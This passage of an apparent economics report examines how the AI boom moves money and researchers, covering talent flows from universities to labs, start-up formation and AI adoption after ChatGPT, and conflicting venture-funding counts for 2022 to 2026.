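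Bai attributes this to technical skills being more specific. A sales manager can sell something else, but an engineer who has spent three years on one company's battery design may find that no other employer uses it. The setback was indeed larger in occupations whose required skills change fastest. Hot markets are unlikely to have just attracted weaker engineers, because the technical workers had been advancing normally before they joined, and the result held when Bai compared people who had left the same employer.

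The study counts anyone who joins a start-up as a gain, including an engineer who leaves Google to do the same work at a smaller company. It is strong evidence that money moves people between employers, but it can't show how many of them were new to the technology.

### Who joins a booming sector

*Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses French payroll records to track who joined the information and communications technology (ICT) sector during the internet boom. The share of skilled workers who took their first job there rose from about 17% in 1996 to 31% in 1999, then fell to 19% by 2004. Experienced workers hardly moved between sectors.

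The boom therefore brought people into the technology, but nearly all of them were beginners. This limits how fast money can expand a field that needs experienced workers. A company can double its offer to a senior researcher overnight, but training someone to doctoral level takes about five years, and training someone to lead a large project takes longer.

The French figures also suggest that the fall in funding after the crash mainly reduced the number of newcomers and did not empty the ICT sector of existing workers. ICT's share of all skilled jobs rose from 12.5% in 1996 to 16.5% in 2001 and was still 15% in 2005. The sector was growing anyway, so not all of the lasting gain came from the boom.

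Skilled workers who started in ICT during the boom earned 5% more at first than similar workers who started elsewhere, but 6% less by 2015. Over fifteen years they lost about €18,000 each. As in Bai's study, the loss was among technical workers, not managers.

Hombert and Matray looked for the cause of the pay loss by comparing workers who entered ICT just before the boom, during it and after the crash. Those who entered before the boom could not have been attracted by it, yet they ended up with the same 6% loss, so it is unlikely that the boom had merely drawn in weaker recruits. Those who entered after the crash had no such loss, so a lasting lack of demand for ICT workers doesn't explain it either. The remaining explanation is that skills learned during the boom went out of date quickly. Job loss contributed little, because almost all of the relative decline in pay happened while people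 stayed with the same employer.

*Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), a newer version of the work, adds that funding went disproportionately to the companies whose workers' productivity later fell the most. Skills go out of date fastest where a technology is advancing fastest, so these losses are compatible with a boom that sped up progress and do not by themselves show that investors chose badly.

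### Measuring AI hiring

For AI, the most direct test compares countries. The OECD publishes an index of AI hiring based on LinkedIn data. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, compared this index with venture investment in AI across European countries. After adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for year-to-year changes that affected all of them, they found that the index was about 2.5 points higher the year after investment doubled. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it disappears without those adjustments. When they looked at individual industries, AI investment did not predict faster employment growth.

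The adjusted comparison is normally the better one, but this index can rise even when AI hiring doesn't, because it measures how much faster hiring of people with AI skills is growing than hiring in general. Suppose a country's employers hire 1,000 people with AI skills out of 100,000 hires in total. If total hiring falls to 80,000 the next year and AI hiring stays at 1,000, the index rises by about 20 points. Readers can't check for this because the OECD doesn't publish the counts of AI hires and total hires.

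Bertamini and colleagues also found that in at least 81 of 208 cases, the index was positive in one download and negative in another taken at a different time. These data can't establish a link between investment and AI hiring, though there may well be one.

Records of individual moves avoid the problem of ratios, but they can miss newcomers to AI. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps how AI workers move between companies in three large markets. It classifies each move by the job the worker is leaving, so it does not count a web programmer's move into a first AI job as an AI move.

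### From universities to companies

Universities began to lose AI researchers long before ChatGPT. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, 68% of these researchers worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001.

Pay is an obvious reason for AI researchers to leave universities for companies. The best-paid 1% in companies earned $595,000 a year in 2001, which later rose to $1.94 million, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to only $392,000. These figures come from 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on the same study. The article also reports that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely as older ones to leave a university, and that about 70% of those who left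 were still in companies five years later.

New AI PhD graduates have also shifted from universities to companies. In 2011, about the same share joined companies (40.9%) as universities (41.6%). By 2022, 70.7% joined companies and 20% joined universities.

Companies also attract researchers with compute. University laboratories built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but under 10% in the 2020s. 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there, because returning to work with graduate students who have very little equipment would be hard. Spending on chips can therefore attract researchers even if it doesn't raise their pay.

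The movement seems to have continued into 2026. *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary, reports that The Atlantic magazine counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. An AI professor who joins a laboratory adds to frontier development but usually not to the number of AI researchers. The summary also says that researchers who leave universities for industry publish an estimated 65% fewer papers, and that some universities have cancelled courses for lack of teachers. Akcigit and colleagues likewise found that researchers who moved published less and patented more. When these researchers publish less, other laboratories and start-ups lose research they could have used for free.

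Some recruits are new to AI. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning a Fields Medal in July 2026. Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. But economists who study AI's effects on jobs don't train models, so not every famous recruit speeds up frontier development.

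Less famous people may matter more. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracked authors who changed research topic and found a net movement into AI from other areas of computing, including 213 authors from computer networks. Immigration also adds people to a country's AI workforce, though some of them would have done AI research wherever they lived. Among AI researchers in US companies, the share born in the US fell by 5.5 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, while the shares born in China and India rose by 3.8 and 2 points, according to bb.lv's *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026).

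| Move | Effect on frontier AI research | Possible cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A graduate takes a first job at a laboratory | One more researcher | Another field loses a recruit |
| A network engineer switches to AI | One more researcher, after retraining | Less work on networks |
| An AI professor joins a laboratory | One more researcher, with far more compute | Fewer open papers and trained students |
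| A researcher moves from one laboratory to another | No more researchers | An interrupted project |
| A researcher leaves to found a laboratory | No more researchers at first | Chips and staff divided among more teams |

### Bidding for the same researchers

Few people have trained a frontier model. A recruiter at Razoroo estimates that 1,000 people in the world, or at most 2,000, can build and release a large foundation model, according to 이's Korean newspaper report *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*. A headhunter estimates that 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training. These are guesses, and recruiters benefit from an impression of scarcity. But pay has risen as one would expect if the supply of these workers could not grow quickly.

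In 2025 Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory and tried to hire its staff from rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, which people at Meta called exaggerated. Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, the head of Apple's foundation model team, more than $200 million over several years. Press reports valued the six-year package of another recruit, Andrew Tulloch, at $1.5 billion. Tulloch left for Anthropic anyway in September 2026, according to *Звезду ИИ-отрасли не удержал рекордный контракт на $1,5 млрд* (2026).

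Company accounts are better evidence of pay than leaked offers. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent about £2.3 million per employee in 2025, 109% more than in 2024, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. Nearly two thirds of that was in shares. Across the whole company, share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee for about 4,000 employees, or roughly $6 billion in total. OpenAI can pay this way because investors value its shares highly. If investors valued them less, employees' total pay would fall even if salaries stayed the same, and employees would have less reason to stay.

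High pay has not given Meta a larger research staff. It hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese analysis that uses figures from the data provider People in AI. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. The analysis also gives a median tenure for researchers of only 0.8 years, but fast hiring can shorten median tenure even if nobody leaves. In a laboratory that grows from 100 researchers to 250 in a year, at least 60% will have joined within that year.

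OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI, according to a SignalFire report cited in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026). But only about 50 researchers and engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Meta in a year, which probably explains only a small part of Anthropic's growth. The moves that make the news are therefore a poor guide to where laboratories find most of their staff.

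Companies are also bidding for beginners, the group that responded most in the French data. At ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, interns with the most sought-after doctoral training can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half of what a doctoral intern typically earned in a month two years earlier, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Higher pay for beginners is more likely than bonuses for stars to enlarge the field, because it can change what students choose to study, but the effect will take several years to appear.

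### New laboratories and deals for teams

Well-known researchers can also raise money to start their own laboratories. Nine of OpenAI's eleven founding members have left, some to join rivals and some to found companies. A new laboratory can train newcomers and try ideas that its founders' former employers rejected. But larger companies can hire its founders away. Thinking Machines Lab, set up by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, resigned in July 2026, saying she was exhausted. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), she was reported two days later to be leading OpenAI's research into AI that improves itself.

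Sometimes a large company hires a start-up's leaders and buys a licence or a minority stake instead of the whole company. In June 2025 Meta paid over $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Scale AI remained a separate company, but its co-founder Alexandr Wang and some of his colleagues went to Meta, where he took charge of the new laboratory. The deal also damaged Scale AI's business, because OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped using its services.

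Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, describes this as a deal to bring in talent, but includes it in the roughly $70 billion that investors put into generative AI companies in the first half of 2025. His figure for the deal, $14.8 billion, is about a fifth of that total. Some of the money recorded as investment in start-ups therefore paid for moving existing workers to a large company.

Bai notes that start-up employees typically accept lower salaries in return for shares that pay off if someone buys the company or it lists on the stock market. If a large company hires the founders in one of these deals and leaves the start-up behind, the other employees' options may become worthless, as 宁 points out. Founders and early investors may make enough money to start again, but an ordinary engineer has more reason to prefer a large company's salary.

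A 2025 report by the US Federal Trade Commission said that such deals might amount to unfair competition, and the Justice Department began to investigate Google's arrangement with the chatbot company Character.AI. If regulators restricted these deals, large companies would probably make more ordinary job offers, and start-ups would have one less way to repay their investors.

### Shared knowledge and interrupted projects

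A researcher who changes employers brings knowledge that papers leave out, such as which training data made a model worse and which promising experiments failed. Chinese engineers call this knowledge a model's recipe. 智能涌现 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who had led the training of models that handle both text and images at Alibaba. After he joined ByteDance in 2024, the company made rapid progress on such models, which became the basis of its video generator Seedance. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a recruit who knows which experiments to skip can be worth a very high salary.

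Laboratories that are behind gain the most from recruiting a rival's employee, since the leader has less to learn from its rivals. These moves therefore narrow the gap between laboratories more clearly than they advance the frontier. They can still advance the frontier when two people who each know half of a solution end up on the same team.

A company's success after a famous hire is weak evidence that the hire caused it, because companies often recruit when they are in trouble and might have recovered without the hire. Meta, for instance, was approaching its rivals' researchers after repeatedly delaying its largest Llama 4 model.

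The old team's losses are easier to see. Apple's foundation model team had only 50 to 60 people when Pang left for Meta in July 2025. Several colleagues followed him, and about a dozen leading researchers and engineers left Apple's AI groups that year. Apple had to appoint a new head and reorganise the team. Turnover uses up working time even when a company can replace everyone. Meta hired 778 research scientists but ended the year with seven fewer people. If each new hire needed three months to learn its systems, Meta would have lost about 195 years of work.

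Projects can also lose people without a rival's offer. Google reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors, who built its Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors left the company. Two of the authors worked for a time on AI that writes code. Google says its science teams have widened their work without changing direction. Such a transfer adds people to frontier AI development but takes them away from using AI to make discoveries in biology.

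### Skills after a bust

The French records suggest that if AI funding collapsed, hiring of beginners would fall first and most experienced people would stay in the sector. Bai's results suggest that the most specialised workers would have the hardest time. Knowing how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one training run is worth a lot to a few companies and much less to anyone else. If those companies all cut back at once, some of that knowledge would go unused and soon be out of date.

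Engineers who build products on AI models would probably find new work more easily, because companies in most industries need software. Some might even speed up AI deployment by moving to banks, hospitals or manufacturers that could not match the laboratories' pay during the boom.

Universities could take back some researchers, but only if they had vacant posts and enough compute to make the work attractive. They might also have fewer students ready to replace researchers who left the field. If a boom takes professors out of teaching, some of the harm comes several years later, when fewer new specialists graduate.

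## Start-ups and AI adoption after ChatGPT

AI spreads through new companies that build products with it and through existing firms that start to use it. The fourth link of the claim is that money and people speed up both. Researchers can study this by comparing the periods before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because cheap AI tools reached almost everyone within a few months and few companies had planned for them.

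The release of ChatGPT changed the technology available to start-ups but not the supply of venture capital. Comparing start-ups before and after the release can show how AI tools affect young companies, including how much they raise, but not what those companies would have done if investors had offered more or less money.

### Smaller teams at existing start-ups

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, with 11 employees on average. It estimated each company's exposure to generative AI, meaning the share of its work that AI could do. The estimate combined the company's mix of jobs just before ChatGPT came out, taken from LinkedIn profiles, with earlier research on the share of each occupation's tasks that generative AI could handle. If six of a company's ten employees had jobs that were 60% exposed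 and the other four had jobs that were 30% exposed, the company's exposure would be 48%. The median start-up's exposure was about 41%.

The researchers then compared more and less exposed start-ups, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same industry or state. Employment at a fully exposed start-up fell by about 8% compared with one with no exposure. Very few companies are close to fully exposed (nine in ten scored 50% or less), and at the median exposure the fall was 3.1%.

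Hiring hardly changed. The fall came from people leaving, mainly junior staff and those who carried out work that others had planned. More of the leavers then spent six months or longer without a job, and more moved to lower-paid work, so most of them probably did not leave by choice.

The smaller teams seem to have produced more. Fully exposed start-ups were about 25% more likely to rank in the top fifth by sales. They also made 64% more contributions to their code on GitHub, but this estimate is weakly significant and covers only the fifth of start-ups that could be matched to GitHub.

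Investors responded too. A fully exposed start-up's chance of raising a venture round rose by 21%, which implies a rise of about 8% at median exposure. Gupta and colleagues also compared venture firms by the industries and states they had invested in before ChatGPT. Firms with more exposed portfolios then made 7% more first investments, but these were 12% smaller, which reduced the average first round from $7.9 million to about $7 million. The total these firms invested did not measurably change, so they spread about the same money over more start-ups, as investors had after the launch of cloud computing.

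Separately, US interest rates had been rising since March 2022, and by that winter many technology companies that had hired freely when rates were low were cutting jobs. The fall in employment also appears between December 2022 and February 2023, when ChatGPT was under three months old and few companies could have reorganised much work around it.

Gupta and colleagues defend their employment result well. It holds when they exclude technology industries, technology jobs, states such as California and New York, or companies that had already raised venture money. The gap also kept widening as the tools spread. It was much larger where a founder had a computer science degree (about 19%, against 5% elsewhere), a difference that interest rates alone would not easily explain.

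The result for venture firms is less certain because the comparison accounts for each firm's age and size, but not for changes in the industries it invests in. If first rounds in software were unusually large in 2021, they would have shrunk afterwards even without ChatGPT.

### More new companies, in more places

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, asked whether AI tools lead more people to start companies. They measured each industry's exposure to AI using data Anthropic publishes on the tasks for which people use its chatbot, Claude. They converted the data into scores for 923 occupations, then scored each industry according to its workers' occupations. Software scores high, car manufacturing is in the middle, and mining is near the bottom.

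After 2022, the number of new firms rose by over 20% more in industries with above-median exposure to AI than in other industries. The difference is only 3.8% in applications to the US tax authority for an employer number. Data on these applications are divided into only about 20 sectors, which combine exposed and unexposed industries, and include many businesses that will never employ anyone. Gupta and colleagues, who counted only start-ups listed in investors' databases, found an increase of 6%. All the estimates are positive, but the highest depends on one commercial business directory.

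The increase in new companies came entirely from firms that began with fewer employees than was typical in their industry. Among start-ups in the Crunchbase database, those in fields exposed to AI had nearly 25% fewer employees at the end of their first year, or about one person fewer on a team of four or five. Still, there were enough new companies to raise total employment at firms less than two years old by about 7%.

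Growth in new firms was stronger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three main venture capital states, and in counties with few workers who specialised in the new firm's industry. A founder who can get help with code, marketing and customer support from an AI tool has less need to live near specialists or investors. Founders in fields exposed to AI also began to mention AI skills more often and fundraising skills less often in their online profiles.

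One weakness is that the Claude data come from December 2024, two years into the period. If software start-ups had multiplied for some other reason, their founders would have used Claude for software, making the industry look more exposed. Bena and colleagues got similar results with data from Microsoft's Copilot, but those data have the same problem. Their ranking of industries is also close to older rankings based on what AI should be able to do, which is more reassuring.

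The recovery from the pandemic could also have raised the number of new firms, but the results were slightly stronger without 2020 and did not change when the researchers accounted for how many firms in each industry had closed in 2020 and 2021. The founders also do not seem to have been people who had lost their jobs. They were more likely than before to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones. However, the researchers could find founder profiles for only about a third of the start-ups. Remote work may explain some of the geographic spread, since many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home.

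### Less need for investors

If AI tools let founders start companies with less money, AI deployment can spread without much venture capital. Suppose a founder used to need four employees and $600,000 to build a product and find the first customers. If AI tools cut this to one employee and $150,000, savings or early sales might cover the cost. In that case, a collapse in venture funding would not stop the company from starting.

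The most direct evidence comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Some of them received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They were also 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Yet they wanted 39.5% less outside capital than the others, and their demand for employees was no higher.

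The researchers chose at random who got the information, so differences in company quality are unlikely to explain the result. The revenue figure should be read with care because the largest gains went to the top tenth of companies, and the typical start-up gained much less. A start-up that wants less money now may want more later, when it needs to hire sales staff or expand abroad.

Start-ups can need less money and also find it easier to raise, and studies of how much they raised give mixed results. *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?* (Impink and Wright, 2025) compared software start-ups that used generative AI to develop products with similar ones that did not. Those that used it raised about 15% less, especially in markets where many competitors had adopted the same tools. But start-ups that aimed at broad markets and adopted AI within six months of its release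 raised about 30% more.

The likely reason is that a tool anyone can rent gives a company an advantage only until its competitors rent it too. A later version, *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, limits the finding to start-ups that used open-source AI and developed their products in the open, where competitors can see and copy the work. A company that uses AI in private might keep its lead longer. Matching similar companies also can't rule out that weaker ones were more likely to turn to AI. Some of the companies that raised less money may have needed less.

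*How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) studied 59,642 first launches on Product Hunt, a website where founders show new digital products to early users. Launches grew 42% more in categories where founders used AI heavily. On average, a product's chance of attracting venture capital did not change, but it improved for founders with a technical background.

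The 42% may be too high. Cao and Bhatia could not see who used AI, so they classified categories by the share of products hosted on quick website-building services. They calculated that share using launches from both before and after AI coding tools arrived. A category that gained many such products would therefore be classified as having high AI use and would also show a large increase in launches.

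| Study | Comparison | Effect on fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Existing start-ups with more or fewer tasks that AI can do | 21% higher chance of a venture round at full exposure |
| Cao and Bhatia | Digital products in categories with heavy or light AI use | No average change, but better odds for technical founders |
| Impink and Wright | Software start-ups that did or did not develop products with AI | 15% less raised, but 30% more for early users in broad markets |
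| Kim and colleagues | Start-ups that did or did not receive examples of AI use | 39.5% less demand for outside capital |

Software start-ups raised their first money about 20% sooner after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out, according to a 2024 study listed on the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research* page. Together, the studies suggest that AI helps a start-up raise money when its founders can do something with the tools that competitors can't. They give little reason to think that AI makes start-ups in general need more money.

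These companies still depend on investors indirectly. Bena and colleagues found that only 1.3% of start-ups selling AI products built core models or infrastructure. About 44% relied heavily on other companies' models, and another 51% combined such models with substantial work of their own. A founder who has never raised venture capital may therefore be renting a model from a laboratory that needed billions from investors to build it. If that laboratory lost its funding and had to raise its prices, the founder's costs would rise. Models that anyone can download would protect some of these companies, but training those models also requires funding.

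### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau's survey of businesses provides the best regular figures on business use of AI in the US. The share of businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) puts the share at 25% in early December 2026, up 0.4 percentage points from Goldman Sachs's previous report.

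Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the Census Bureau changed its survey question that month. The survey used to ask about AI use in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that uses AI to write advertisements may not think of that as producing its goods. Using the old question, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in late 2025 that firms using AI employed 11% of workers, and concluded that demand was surprisingly weak. Using the new question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put that share at 32% for the months around the turn of the year.

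Surveys of individuals show higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18% of firms said they had adopted AI. Large firms use AI more and employ more people, which explains part of the gap. Some employees also use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

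Much of this use is shallow. Among firms with AI in at least one business function, 57% used it in no more than three, according to the news site TechInformed. Bonney and colleagues found that workers use generative AI at 23% of firms, and that about 65% of these firms use it for three or fewer kinds of task, such as writing or searching for information. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these businesses, which are probably more ambitious than most, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

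Companies' use of AI has grown more than its reported effect on their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, little changed from a year earlier. This share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it can stay flat while gains grow at companies that already had some.

AI use is growing steadily, but more slowly than the investment. The share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 25% in the year to December 2026, an increase of nearly 40%. This suggests that something other than money determines how quickly most firms adopt AI, although adoption might have been even slower without the investment.

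### More code than finished products

AI should spread most easily in software, because programmers adopted it early and can test what it produces. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

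At those rates, a team that used to make 100 code changes for every 10 releases would make 280 changes for 13 releases. Some of the extra changes may improve quality in ways that a count of releases doesn't measure. Others may be experiments, corrections to AI-written code, or unrequested features.

One would expect this gap when AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a product takes 20 weeks, with 8 spent writing code and 12 spent deciding what to build, testing it with customers and getting approval. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the product takes 14 weeks, and the team can finish 43% more products a year. Even if coding took no time, the product would still take 12 weeks, so investors can't get below that by paying for more programmers or better coding tools. They can get more products by funding more teams, but each product then has to find customers.

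### Why organisations wait

A firm with plenty of money may still have good reasons to delay adopting AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from the venture firm Omega Venture Partners, models a company that can install an AI system now, wait a year, or run a small pilot first. Installing is expensive and hard to undo, and a system built around today's models captures only part of the improvement in next year's models.

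A hypothetical insurer that looks two years ahead can install a claims-handling system for $10 million and earn $8 million a year from it with current models. A system installed now will capture a quarter of any improvement next year. A pilot costs $1 million and teaches the staff enough to raise later earnings by a fifth. The table shows the insurer's total gain in millions of dollars, ignoring anything it would learn from a full installation.

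| What a new system would earn next year | Install now | Wait a year | Pilot now, install next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | −10 + 8 + 9 = **7** | 12 − 10 = **2** | −1 + 14.4 − 10 = **3.4** |
| $20 million | −10 + 8 + 11 = **9** | 20 − 10 = **10** | −1 + 24 − 10 = **13** |

In Tewari's model, the insurer should install now if AI models are improving slowly, but if they are improving quickly, waiting is better and running a pilot is best. If venture money speeds up frontier development, it could therefore temporarily slow full deployment at firms that can afford either choice. The effect disappears if the insurer can easily swap in a new AI model. Tewari's model leaves out competition, and a rival that installed now might take the insurer's customers.

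Other delays come from the way organisations work. Evans argues that somebody first has to notice where a tool could help. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, which gave start-ups ideas but no money, is consistent with this. Older companies also have more procedures to rewrite. Gupta and colleagues extended their study to 464,877 firms of all ages and found that employment fell by about 12% at fully exposed firms up to five years old, but hardly at all at those more than 25 years old.

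In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan base a general argument on such delays. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between tasks where someone can check the answer, such as coding, and open-ended ones. If they are right, doubling investment in AI again would speed up the arrival of better models more than it would speed up their use.

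There is a reasonable case against this view. Organisations changed slowly in the past partly because new tools still needed people to operate them. An AI agent that takes over a whole task, using existing documents and software, requires the organisation to change much less. AI can also help with reorganisation, by mapping procedures or moving data out of an old system. And if cheap advice nearly doubled revenue on average in the start-up experiment, part of the organisational problem may be quick to solve, at least in small firms.

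AI might also spread through new companies replacing old ones, even if the old ones don't change. A start-up that has used AI from its first day has no procedures to rewrite, and it can take customers from a slower competitor. Venture capital could speed up deployment most by letting such companies grow before they make a profit. The increase in start-ups since 2022 fits this argument, but most of the new firms are tiny, and it takes years for a company of four people to replace one of 40,000. Many AI start-ups also sell to the large firms they might otherwise replace, so they have to wait for those firms' committees to approve the purchase.

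US businesses have so far shown no sign of planning a sudden change in their use of AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were doing so in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a government study. In 2023, businesses had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Managers seem to have learned how long adoption takes in their own firms. However, their forecasts cover only six months, and they are poorly placed to foresee competition from new firms built around AI from the start.

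## Financial records of the AI boom, 2022 to 2026

AI companies received 30% of the world's venture investment in 2022 and 61% in 2025 ($258.7 billion of $427.1 billion), according to the OECD. Funding records like these are evidence on the first link of the claim, that a platform shift draws money. They also show who got the money, which matters for the third and fourth links because funding a frontier laboratory speeds up different work from funding a start-up that sells software to dentists.

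AI's share of venture funding kept rising in 2026. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports that AI received $495.5 billion of the $698.3 billion invested in the first nine months, or 71%, according to CB Insights, a company that tracks private firms. CB Insights had put AI's share of 2025 funding at only about half, so the rise was steeper than a comparison with the OECD's 61% suggests. *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026), by the consultancy Bain, gives even lower figures.

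| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 30% | – | – | 61% | – |
| CB Insights | – | – | – | Nearly 50% | 71% |
| Bain | – | 7% | 15% | Over 25% | – |

Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of an AI company. If an accounting software firm adds a chatbot and then raises $50 million, a broad definition counts all of it as AI investment and a narrow one counts none. For the first nine months of 2026, the data company Tracxn counted $383.5 billion in funding for AI companies worldwide, according to ETV Bharat's *India AI Funding Nearly Doubles To Record $1.6 Billion In Jan-Sep 2026* (2026). That is 23% less than CB Insights found.

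Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI, and SVB's *State of the Markets* (2026) estimates that two in five "AI" companies do. This probably distorts the number of AI companies more than the amount invested, since OpenAI and Anthropic received 46% of what CB Insights counted as AI investment.

Investment outside AI does not seem to have fallen overall. By CB Insights' count, total investment doubled from the same months of 2025 and AI investment grew 2.8-fold, so investment in everything else must have grown from roughly $170 billion to $203 billion. As in the internet boom, AI seems to have attracted more new money than it diverted from other fields, although some fields may have lost funding.

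### Three counts of the same nine months

Three widely quoted sources for global venture capital totals are CB Insights, the start-up database Crunchbase and the accounting firm KPMG. The National Law Review gives the Crunchbase figures, and Newmoney's *KPMG* gives the KPMG figures. The first-half figures below are the nine-month totals minus the third-quarter totals.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
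|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | 511 | 187 | 698 |
| Crunchbase | 520 | 159 | 679 |
| KPMG | 557 | 171 | 728 |

The nine-month totals are within about 7% of each other, but the source with the highest figure changes between periods. KPMG's is highest for the first half and CB Insights' for the third quarter, so a broader definition at one firm does not by itself explain the differences.

Venture capital databases report different totals partly because they count different deals as venture capital. CB Insights' third-quarter figure for Europe includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club. Databases can also record the same round at different times, either when the company announces it or as each part closes. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, and the round had grown to $122 billion by the end of March.

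The counts also change after publication. KPMG (2025) first reported $120.7 billion across 7,579 deals for the third quarter of 2025. Three months later, it had revised these figures to $125.6 billion (up 4%) and 9,434 deals (up 24%), according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. A $2 million round may take months to reach a database, while a billion-dollar round is in the news the same day.

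Late reporting makes the number of deals look as if it is always falling. CB Insights found 23% fewer deals in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. KPMG counted 8,341 deals in the same quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源*. That is 12% below its revised figure for a year earlier but 10% above its original figure for that period. If CB Insights later raises its own count by 24%, most of the fall will disappear. Its nine-month count, which is down 18%, is somewhat better evidence of a decline because it includes older quarters, for which late reports have had more time to arrive. The growth in dollars is far too large for late reporting to explain.

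### Who got the money

By CB Insights' count, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, together about a third of venture funding worldwide. The two took over 60% of US venture dollars in the first half of the year, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*.

The median deal grew only from $3 million in 2025 to $3.4 million, while the average more than doubled to $49.8 million. Crunchbase found that about a third of the money in the third quarter went to 27 companies that each raised at least $1 billion. India shows the same pattern on a small scale. Its AI start-ups raised almost twice as much as a year earlier, but in 42% fewer rounds, and the number of companies raising money for the first time fell by 60%.

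Still, the boom extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Without them, the world total for the nine months would be about $471 billion, about a third more than the whole market, including those two, raised in the same months of 2025.

The OECD found that US companies received about 75% of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, while US investors supplied about 56%, so foreign investors funded part of the American build-up. China and the UK each received about 5%. Venture investment in Europe has since risen, reaching $28.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the most in four years, according to KPMG.

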